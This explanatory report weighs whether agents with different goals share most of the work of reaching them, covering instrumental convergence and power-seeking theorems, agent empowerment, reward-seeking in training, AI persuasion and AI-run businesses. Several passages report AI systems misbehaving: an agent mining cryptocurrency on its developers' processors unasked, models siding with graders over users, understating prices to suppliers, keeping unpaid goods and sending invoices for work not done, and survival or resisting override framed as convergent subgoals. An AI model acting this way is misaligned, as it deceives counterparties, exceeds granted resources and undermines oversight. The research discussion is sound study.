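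People's tastes can be hard to put into words as well as private. For *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of app screens, and any two people agreed about 62 percent of the time. The researchers' system predicted a new person's choices with 61.1 percent accuracy before asking anything, and with 62.1 percent accuracy after eight comparisons, which took two or three minutes. In a separate test, 12 new users still preferred the screens it chose for them, which won 60 percent of their comparisons. Screens that another model chose from the users' written descriptions of their tastes won 51 percent. The users' choices apparently revealed something that their descriptions had left out.

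### What nobody has discovered

A cure may depend on a biological mechanism that nobody has found. An agent might still be able to infer the mechanism by combining published results, in which case the difficulty would be computational. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found a positive association between a model's capacity for discovery and the facts that occurred exactly once in its training data. If that relationship is causal, learning more rare facts would help a model discover new ones. But suppose a drug causes a side effect only after ten years of treatment, and nobody has taken it for that long. The agent may find reasons to suspect the side effect, but it can't be confident that the effect exists, or know how common it is, until people have taken the drug for ten years.

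### What learning costs

A competent agent doesn't need all this knowledge at the start. As in Yudkowsky's science-for-now argument, it can adopt subgoals such as asking questions, reading documents and practicing a skill. These methods are largely the same for every goal. An agent that can run an interview or a clinical trial can do so for many purposes, so these skills belong in K, the shared knowledge.

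This reply doesn't show that learning takes about the same effort for every goal, and the shared-competence claim depends on that effort. Learning takes little effort when an agent can buy the data or search for it. The agent could read all 32 works on rural dropout in very little time, and a photograph of the mosaic would replace 1.5 million bits of memory. Learning preferences can also take little data. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a model that judges chatbot answers according to each user's taste. Its accuracy was 59.8 percent with one example of the user's preferences and 72.7 percent with three, but a fourth brought no improvement. The first few examples helped a lot, but the model was still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

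General knowledge can also replace some data. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimated people's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for something, before seeing any of their choices. Its estimates were about as useful as data from 6 to 40 surveyed people. Most of that value came from the model's knowledge of the task, and little from its knowledge of the individual. A company could therefore skip a very small survey, but would still need a larger one to learn much more about its customers.

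Learning is much harder if the agent has only one chance. Suppose it wants to grow a plant from the last surviving seed of a species. It can practice on related plants, but if this species needs unusual conditions, the agent may discover them only by killing the seed. A larger budget would pay for better equipment and more practice on related plants, but it couldn't replace the seed.

For some goals, an agent can get no feedback on whether it has succeeded. An agent that wants to arrange a garden as the late owner would have liked can study her letters and photographs. Once it has learned all it can from them, nobody can tell it whether she would have preferred roses or lavender by the gate. It can improve its guess using knowledge of similar people, as the language models did with demographics, but it can never remove the remaining uncertainty. Its efficiency is also hard to define, because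 nobody can measure its success.

### A week of interviews and a ten-year trial

To compare this work with the shared work, return to the earlier example, where K = 70 and M, the shared means, is 25, and let each unit be one week. Suppose two agents each do everything in sequence. One wants to rearrange a shop to suit its regular customers and needs a week to interview them. The other wants to prevent a disease with a drug and must follow patients for ten years to find out whether the drug works. Each also has four weeks of other goal-specific work.

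| | Shop | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge and means, K + M | 95 weeks | 95 weeks |
| Gathering the missing knowledge | 1 week | 520 weeks |
| Other goal-specific work | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 100 weeks | 619 weeks |
| Goal-specific share of the total | 5% | 85% |

With these figures, the goal-specific part is larger than the shared part whenever gathering the missing knowledge takes more than 91 weeks. If the agents could learn and plan 100 times as quickly, while customers, patients and the acquisition of resources took as long as before, K would fall to 0.7 weeks and the other goal-specific work to 0.04 weeks. The totals would then be about 27 weeks for the shop and 546 weeks for the drug, so the drug would take about 20 times as long as the shop instead of 6 times.

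Money can shorten some of the wait by paying for trials to run at the same time. If each candidate drug has a one-in-four chance of working, finding one that works by testing them one after another takes 40 years on average. Testing ten at the same time takes ten years and has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one that works, if their outcomes are independent. The trial could be shorter if an early sign, such as a change in the patients' blood, reliably predicted the outcome. But somebody would first have to show that the sign was reliable, which could take ten years.

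The comparison looks very different if we measure effort instead of elapsed time. Following the patients might take only one week of work per year, or ten weeks in all. The drug would then take 109 weeks of effort and the shop 100, so the two agents would be about equally efficient by this measure. The agent developing the drug could also pursue other goals during the trial. Elapsed time would still matter, though, to someone who needed the drug within five years.

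The comparison also depends on whether K includes work that others have already done. If the agent inherits its knowledge and equipment, only the goal-specific work remains, and the drug takes 524 weeks compared with 5 for the shop. If K includes the centuries of work behind human science, say 70,000 weeks, the two totals differ by less than 1 percent. The larger K may be appropriate for describing how much knowledge the agents have in common, but a person choosing between two projects today would care about the work that remains.

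### Are such goals exotic or ordinary?

Many everyday goals require knowledge that a general world model lacks. People want to please a particular friend, repair a particular roof or run a shop in a particular street, and general training data contains little about any of these. Some common goals are also hard to learn from experience. Parents who want a child to have a good life may wait decades for the result and can't raise the same child twice. Foresters plant trees that somebody else will cut down. Finding cures, one of the two goals at the start of this report, often requires long trials.

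However, most everyday gaps are quick to fill. The friend can answer a question, and a builder can inspect the roof in an hour. Many goals also don't require exact knowledge, as the 12 people who preferred their personalized screens showed. And some missing knowledge is useful for many goals. If an experiment reveals how cells age, agents seeking hundreds of different cures can use the result, so much of the effort behind it belongs in K. A trial of one drug for one disease helps with far fewer goals.

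The argument for ordinary goals makes a convincing case that agents often lack knowledge they need, but so does the opposing argument that they can usually obtain it easily. None of these studies measures how many goals involve a long wait, a single chance or no feedback, so the share of goals for which the missing knowledge is hard to obtain is uncertain. That share probably also depends on how ambitious the goals are. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips can buy a machine and some wire, but one that wants as many as possible over the next million years would need to know how machines, mines and its own successors hold up over that time, which nobody has been able to test.

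## Why do different goals lead through the same intermediate steps?

Knowledge is only one part of the sum C(g) = K + M + s(g). The shared-competence claim also assumes that agents with very different goals want the same means, represented by M. Arbital gives the example of a traveler on a distant planet who finds huge metal pipes and superconducting cables carrying electricity. The traveler can't tell whether the builders wanted cars, computers or something else, but can tell that somebody planned the structure, because almost anyone who makes things on a large scale has to move materials and energy efficiently.

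The instrumental convergence thesis generalizes this. As Bostrom stated it in 2012, some subgoals improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

### The lists of Omohundro and Bostrom

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early list of convergent subgoals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* contains a similar one.

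| Subgoal | Why it helps with most final goals |
|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that no longer exists can't work toward its goal |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would work toward something else |
| Better thinking | The agent finds better plans and makes fewer mistakes |
| Better technology | The agent gets more out of the same materials and energy |
| More resources | The agent can carry out larger plans, or more of them |

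Only Bostrom's list has a separate entry for technology. Omohundro adds a drive to guard against counterfeit success, such as when an agent tampers with its own measure of how well it is doing.

Omohundro argues that because all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and usable energy, "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Better thinking helps with every later decision, which is a reason to improve it early. Arbital makes the same point about inventions, since an agent that invents something early gets more uses from the same effort.

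An agent can pursue these subgoals without a separate drive for each, as Soares argued about curiosity. In Arbital's comparison, people buy plane tickets because they want to go somewhere, whether or not they enjoy buying tickets.

The thesis also allows exceptions. Arbital calls a strategy convergent if at least 90 percent of goals seem to call for it, so a convergent strategy need not suit every goal. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips without superconductors will not use superconductors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an exception to keeping the same goal. If other agents will deal only with partners they trust, an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honors contracts.

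### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). The philosopher Christian Tarsney describes its main assumptions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In the model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent divides its resources among them at each step. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources each choice produces for the next step.

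Suppose an agent has 10 units of energy and cares only about what happens in its factory. Mining a nearby valley uses 2 units and yields 5, leaving the agent with 13. It can then carry out any factory plan that needs up to 13 units, including every plan it could carry out before. Whatever it wants the factory to produce, it can do at least as well as before, so it has a reason to mine the valley even though it doesn't care about the valley itself.

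The conclusion fails if mining uses more energy than it yields, or if the factory can't wait for the extra energy. It can also fail if the agent cares about the valley. In Arbital's example, people who love a particular oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if the wood would serve many other goals. And an agent with a small, bounded goal and a penalty for side effects might take only what it needs.

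### One village or three towns

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a result about options rather than resources in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a traveler can take a train to a village or to a hub, where other trains leave for three towns. The traveler will settle permanently in the village or one of the towns. Being at the hub has no value, and the longer journey has no downside.

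A goal gives each of the four places a score. If a computer draws the scores independently from one continuous distribution, each place is equally likely to have the highest score. The hub is therefore the better choice for three out of four goals. It would meet Arbital's 90 percent standard if it led to nine towns.

The same result follows without random draws. Four different scores, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned in 24 ways, and the village gets the highest score in 6 of them. Each goal that favors the village can be turned into three that favor the hub by swapping the village's score with that of each of the three towns in turn.

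Turner and colleagues use exchanges like this to prove their theorem for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if the lasting outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of any goal's scores favor the first action as favor the second. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds a lower limit on how strong this tendency is. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of goals that favor seeking it.

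Survival is a special case. A researcher can represent shutdown as a state that leads nowhere else, like the village. In the video game Pac-Man, the player may have to choose between running into a ghost and staying alive, which keeps thousands of other lasting outcomes possible. Most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a set of goals. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the village averages 0.5 and the hub averages 0.75, the expected highest of three scores. A traveler who knew the goal before choosing a train would average 0.8, so one who always went to the hub and looked at the goal only on arrival would do 94 percent as well.

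Delay weakens the effect. If arriving one step later multiplies the value by 0.9, the hub is best for 67.5 percent of goals. If the multiplier is below two-thirds, the village is best for most goals.

### Which goals should count?

The figure of three in four depends on treating the four places alike. Suppose instead that the village's score ranges evenly from 0 to 2 and each town's from 0 to 1. The village scores above 1 half the time, which no town can match, so the hub is best for only 37.5 percent of goals. If the traveler is certain to want the village, the hub is best for none.

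The theorem remains true in these cases because it counts rearrangements. In the three other versions of the example, each of which gives the wider range to one of the towns, the hub is best for 87.5 percent of goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. AI designers try to choose good goals rather than drawing them at random. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

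The theorem also assumes an agent that acts perfectly in a finite world it can fully observe. Turner's thesis extends the result to many imperfect decision procedures, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward used in training, can redirect them toward different outcomes.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent toward certain choices, with no guarantee that it will make them. *The Veto Variable* replies that its own claim, that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, follows from premises about the agent's persistence and involves no distribution of goals. This avoids the problem of how to count goals, but the argument depends on premises that an agent built to do one job and stop may not satisfy. A bias is enough to support the shared-competence claim, which concerns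 most goals and allows exceptions.

Tarsney agrees that power is a convergent subgoal but proves that neither power nor any other convergent subgoal can rank all of an agent's options. For example, a rail pass for the whole country gives a traveler more power than one for the north alone. A northern pass and a southern pass are harder to compare, because some goals call for one and some for the other. In such cases, knowing that an agent wants power doesn't help predict what it will do, and two agents that both seek power might take different routes from the start.

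*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that several well-known statements of the thesis say only that certain subgoals are useful, which doesn't show that agents will pursue them. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco would help someone get there, but nobody should buy it if another airline charges $400. The paper adds that pursuing power doesn't mean pursuing it to a catastrophic degree, as most people sometimes try to earn money without trying to disempower humanity. This second point exposes a serious gap in arguments that AI will cause a disaster, but it weakens the shared-competence claim much less, because that claim requires only that agents use common means, however far they pursue them.

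### How much of the difficulty do agents share?

A more serious problem for the claim is that the theorems count goals and don't measure work. Suppose the hub is 1 hour away, and the three towns are 1, 5 and 50 hours beyond it. The hub is still the right choice for three goals in four if travel time doesn't affect the scores. But the full journeys take 2, 6 and 51 hours, so the shared hour is half of the shortest and about 2 percent of the longest.

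Shared subgoals give agents shared competence only if the shared steps make up most of the difficulty of reaching each goal. A novelist and a chess player both need food, rent and a quiet room, but getting these is seldom the hardest part of writing a great novel or winning a championship. But a car maker and a tractor maker both need steel, electricity, machine tools and trained workers, which probably account for most of the effort, and the two could exchange factories at moderate cost.

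The wording of a subgoal also affects how much shared competence it implies. Arbital notes that "acquire resources" is much more likely to be convergent than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", since there may be a better method than the one specified. But a wheat farmer and a patent lawyer both acquire resources, and neither could easily do the other's job. The subgoals that nearly every agent shares are the broadest ones, and sharing them implies the least overlap in skills. If money buys most other means, however, agents with different goals could all earn it in whatever way pays best, and then they would need the same skills.

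The shared steps matter more when the goal is ambitious, since an agent with a modest goal can skip most of them. A paperclip maximizer might spend a long instrumental phase gaining resources and improving its abilities, and later turn everything it has into paperclips. An agent that wanted as many happy people as possible could spend the first phase in much the same way.

Growth in the first phase can make up for large differences in the second. Suppose two agents double their resources every year, and one needs 1,000 times as much as the other to produce the same amount of what it wants. Ten more years of doubling would close the gap. This works only while there are resources left to acquire. Once both agents have everything within reach, the more efficient one will achieve a thousand times as much as the other.

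Dividing the future in this way also assumes that the final goal stays the same during the first phase. A small research charity that grows into a huge company may come to care about profit and publicity, and may end up using its resources in ways that have little to do with why it began collecting them.

### Measuring control without mentioning a goal

Turner and colleagues' definition of power averages over a set of goals, but an older measure, empowerment, doesn't require any. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action can carry about its later situation. An agent that can reliably reach any of n situations has an empowerment of log₂(n) bits, so the traveler at the hub has 1.58 bits and one who has settled in the village has 0. Options count only if the agent controls them. If a machine has three levers and each one produces a random result,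 the empowerment is 0 because the choice of lever makes no difference.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested whether empowerment tracks how well such agents do their tasks. They used a version called effective empowerment, which depends on the actions an agent actually takes, so an agent with many options scores poorly if it can't find or use them. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation would score 0, so the researchers gave the agents many goals to vary their behavior. The calculation uses only observations and actions. Roughly, a neural network learns to predict later observations with and without the agent's action as input, and the estimate is how much the action improves the predictions.

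In two text-based puzzles where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, the estimates were close to them, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents that could not reason step by step before acting lost most of their empowerment, which fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid-navigation puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-stacking puzzle.

Song and colleagues then compared four language models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Empowerment and task reward were strongly correlated on three of the sites, at 0.83 to 0.94, but had no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop. The agents already had plenty of control there, and the researchers suggest that the agents had difficulty reasoning about prices. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, still higher than for simple measures of how varied an agent's behavior was, which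 reached at most 0.16.

High empowerment can also be useless. On an imitation of the discussion site Reddit, one model did badly but had a high empowerment score because it left for real websites in 40 percent of its attempts. In a customer-service test for airlines, larger models had both more empowerment and more success. In a similar test for shops, all the models failed at least 93 percent of the time, and the smaller ones had more empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

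One experiment shows a convergent subgoal in a working AI system. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website, so an agent had to find them before doing its tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones (true empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can). Logging in earned no reward of its own, but it was useful because it opened up much more of the site for any task.

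These results fit the distinction between shared steps and shared difficulty. Empowerment predicted success fairly well where the main problem was getting to the right place, but not where agents got there easily and then had to reason about what they found. The evidence comes from only a few models, which are now old.

### Training on many tasks at once

An agent can also pick up widely useful strategies without working out that they are useful, because training on many tasks can select for them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij, Paul Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an essay with an earlier toy model, proposes that more varied training makes agents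 more likely to develop reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a reward instead of just doing the task.

Training on many games could favor general strategies because they have more chances to earn rewards than tricks that work in only one game. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 training attempts at a single game. A trick that works only in that game and a strategy that works in every game can each earn rewards up to 10,000 times. If the same 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 games, each trick has only 100 chances to earn a reward, while the general strategy still has 10,000. The agent can then come to favor the general strategy even if it rarely used it at first.

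Reward-seeking could be a general strategy of this kind. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

The same logic applies to arithmetic, reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, which are clearly forms of competence. It also applies to reward-seeking, which is less welcome. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that working out what the grader wants is a reliable way to earn a high reward under almost any reward function. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users,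 wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways, so it is unclear which difference is responsible.

A trait can also spread without contributing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success, using reward in place of reproduction. In a simulation where rewards depended only on the hidden quality of each action, traits that merely correlated with quality became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Agents trained for different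 goals could therefore behave alike partly because they share habits that help none of them. This makes similar behavior weak evidence of shared competence unless removing the common trait makes the agents worse at their tasks.

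## Can money, compute and influence be turned into almost any end?

Agents with very different goals have reason to gather resources, but a resource helps an agent only if the agent can use it to get what it wants. The shared-competence claim depends on this usually being possible, so that the same money and machines would help one agent make paperclips and another find cures. How far this holds depends on the resource and the goal.

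### Hobbes, Simmel and Rawls

In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means; to obtain some future apparent good". The definition covers any good. Hobbes counted strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers, and riches, reputation and friends as instruments for acquiring more power, so power tends to grow faster the more of it a person has.

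In his 1900 book *Philosophy of money*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel called money "the purest reification of means", a phrase quoted in the essay *Georg Simmel’s Philosophy of Money*. To reify an abstract idea is to give it a concrete form. Simmel described money this way because, unlike a hammer, which is also a means, it has no shape that limits it to certain jobs. One heading in the book refers to "the unlimited possibilities for the utilization of money".

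John Rawls drew up a longer list in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). To compare the shares of people with different aims, he used primary goods, "things that every rational man is presumed to want". These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and self-respect. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that such goods do not help equally with every idea of a good life. Income and liberty are much more useful to someone who wants to travel or collect paintings than to someone who thinks people can live well only in a community where everybody shares the same way of life.

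### Fungibility as conversion

Here, a means is fungible if an agent can convert it into many other things at a tolerable loss. (Lawyers and economists usually use the word for goods whose units are interchangeable, such as barrels of the same oil.) A description of a conversion has to include what the agent gives up, what it gets, the rate of exchange and the loss.

Suppose a charity has a van worth $10,000 and needs vaccines that cost $5 a dose. A dealer pays $8,000 for the van, so the charity gets 1,600 doses instead of 2,000, a loss of 20 percent. Losses compound over successive conversions, so three that each lose 20 percent leave about 51 percent of the original value.

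The rate can also change with the amount. The charity can buy 1,600 doses at the usual price, but if it wanted a billion, manufacturers would first have to build more factories. Many conversions are hard to reverse. An observatory can turn $10 million into a telescope mirror, but it would struggle to sell the mirror for that much. An agent that might change its plans therefore has a reason to keep its money and buy specialized equipment as late as it can.

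### Unequal returns

Even when resources can be converted without loss, goals differ in how much they gain from extra resources. If achievement is proportional to R^k, where R is the amount of resources and k depends on the goal, doubling the resources multiplies achievement by 2^k.

| How achievement grows | Effect of doubling resources | Resources needed to double achievement |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (k = 1) | 100% more | 2 times as much |
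| As the square root (k = 0.5) | 41% more | 4 times as much |
| As the 0.1 power (k = 0.1) | 7% more | 1,024 times as much |
| Not at all, because the goal is capped and the agent has reached the cap | No change | No amount is enough |

A paperclip company might be close to the first row, since a second factory makes about as many paperclips as the first. Research can be closer to the third row if the easy discoveries come early. If resources double every year, an agent in the first row doubles its achievement every year, and an agent in the third row doubles it every ten years.

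In the earlier example, the shared means M cost 25 units. If the cost rises in proportion to the amount of resources acquired, doubling achievement raises it to 50 for the proportional goal and 25,600 for the goal with k = 0.1. The two agents could acquire resources by the same methods and still differ greatly in efficiency, because one would need 512 times as much as the other. Only the goal with k = 0.1 requires the extra resources, so their cost belongs in s(g), the goal-specific part.

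An agent with a capped goal, such as having one statue repaired, soon runs out of uses for money. It could pay for a second inspection to check that the repair worked, but if it is already 99 percent sure, it can gain at most one percentage point of confidence.

The percentages in the table depend on how one measures achievement. For example, a chess rating of 3,000 is not twice as good as one of 1,500 in any useful sense. A safer method is to choose two standards, such as a drug that cures half of patients and one that cures nine-tenths, and ask how many times as many resources the higher one requires.

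### What money can't buy

Money is useful only where somebody has something to sell. Bookophile's *The Philosophy of Money*, an essay on Simmel's book, gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, who saved gold and silver coins from the wreck but couldn't use them on his island. An agent with enough money to buy the world's whole output of steel would have a milder form of the same problem, because extra money would get it no more steel until somebody built another steelworks.

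There are other reasons why some things can't be bought. The law forbids people to sell their votes. Nobody can sell a cure that nobody has discovered, though money can pay for the search. In other cases, paying for something spoils it. An agent can hire someone to act like a friend or read out an apology, but that isn't enough if it wants real friendship or remorse. Money can still help indirectly, for example by paying for a train ticket to visit a friend.

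A third group consists of goods whose worth depends on rank, which economists call positional goods. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million competing for a single prize, and a company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each has a 10 percent chance. If one company doubles its spending, its chance rises to 2 in 11, or about 18 percent. If all ten double their spending, each has a 10 percent chance again, and together they have spent another $10 million. Money is a good way to come first for an agent richer than its rivals, but it can't help everyone who wants to be first.

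These exceptions only slightly weaken the shared-competence claim for goals such as making paperclips, which require ordinary goods in ordinary quantities. They matter more for very ambitious agents, which reach the limits of supply, and for goals about other people's feelings or relative standing.

### Computing power and the problem of checking

Compute, or processing power, is also very flexible. The same chips can run a chess program or a protein-folding program, and their owner can rent them out for money. The developers of an AI agent called ROME reported that during training, the agent used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

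How much extra compute helps an agent reach a goal depends largely on whether the agent can check its work. Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each try. If a program can recognize a correct solution, 100 independent tries give the AI a 99.4 percent chance of finding one. If the AI has no way to tell which solutions are correct, it has to pick one of the 100 at random, and its chance of being right is still only 5 percent.

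Without a way to check its answers, an AI can try a problem many times and choose the most common answer. This works well when correct answers match and mistakes are scattered. But if the AI reaches the right answer in 5 percent of its tries and the same wrong answer in 20 percent, choosing the most common answer makes it more likely to be wrong.

Competition mathematics is a favorable case for turning compute into results. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results for its R1-Zero model on a contest for American high-school students. Training on problems whose answers a program could check raised the model's score from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Choosing the most common of 64 answers then raised it to 86.7 percent, removing about half of the remaining errors but using 64 times as much computation per question.

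Leading models now use far more computation on each task. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on an index of test results with a score of 65. It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote almost four times as much text as the median competing system. An agent that must answer a customer within a minute can't run for that long.

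Ordinary office work is harder to check than mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them lead its own index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference would gain little from writing a hundred drafts, since it might not pick the best one.

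However, more resources may not help much even when success can be checked reliably. A file whose SHA-512 hash is zero would be easy to recognize but hopelessly hard to find, and extra processors can't shorten a ten-year drug trial.

### Influence and consent

Influence is the ability to get other people to act in ways that serve one's goal. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of many people united by consent under one person or government. Unlike a truck, which works for whoever has the key, a donor, voter or employee has to agree and can later change their mind.

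AI systems have become very good at persuading people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

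| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The human experts had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations.

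The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups, the number of factual claims per conversation closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. In effect, the AI was converting compute into influence, and this did not depend on its claims being true.

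The fourth experiment converted influence into money. People received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but the experiment can't show how much it could raise outside a study. Participants could give at most £1, from a bonus they had just received. The canvassers came from a firm that had previously raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, so their usual methods may work much better than typing.

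Most of the influence also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about giving.

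Influence of this kind is most useful to an agent that needs a single decision from someone, such as a signature, a vote or a payment. An agent that needs people's support for decades would have to keep persuading them or give them their own reasons to continue.

### Can AI agents make money?

A skilled persuader may not be able to run a business, which also involves choosing products, setting prices and tracking stock. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claude could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system.

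The shopkeeper, which the staff called Claudius, was good at finding suppliers but lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than it had paid. Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend*, its review of the first phase, that "we would not hire Claudius".

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase that went better, with newer models and better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business rarely had a week with a loss, and it opened machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a request.

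A second AI, which acted as Claudius's manager, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs also agreed to a contract to sell onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from the same training that makes the models helpful assistants, because it led them to behave more like a friend than a trader.

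Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

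Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, gives these results:

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

The best model multiplied its starting money by 31. Progress has also been fast. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, and the later Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

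Paying for a more expensive model brought little benefit at the top of the table. Astra cost nearly eight times as much to run as Sol and finished with 7.5 percent more money. If earnings grew as the 0.1 power of spending, the difference would have been about 23 percent. The comparison is only a rough guide to the returns on compute, because the two models differ in more than how much compute they use.

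In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of AIs running vending machines, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It realized that it was being tested, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It also placed small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

Some models earned part of their money dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 once understated its previous distributor's prices by about 21% to a new supplier. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Such tactics trade reputation for money. A bad reputation does little harm in a simulation that ends after a year, but a real shop that cheated its suppliers could soon have trouble finding new ones.

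### Real businesses in 2026

Agents have done much worse when they had to start a business from scratch. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they used about $2,800 worth of computation and spent another $360 between them, but had no revenue. Almost all of them chose to be inactive most of the time. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers canceled the invoices.

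A larger experiment began on November 30. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. They had bank accounts, payment systems and web hosting. The rules prohibited unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, as the list in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* confirms.

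| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

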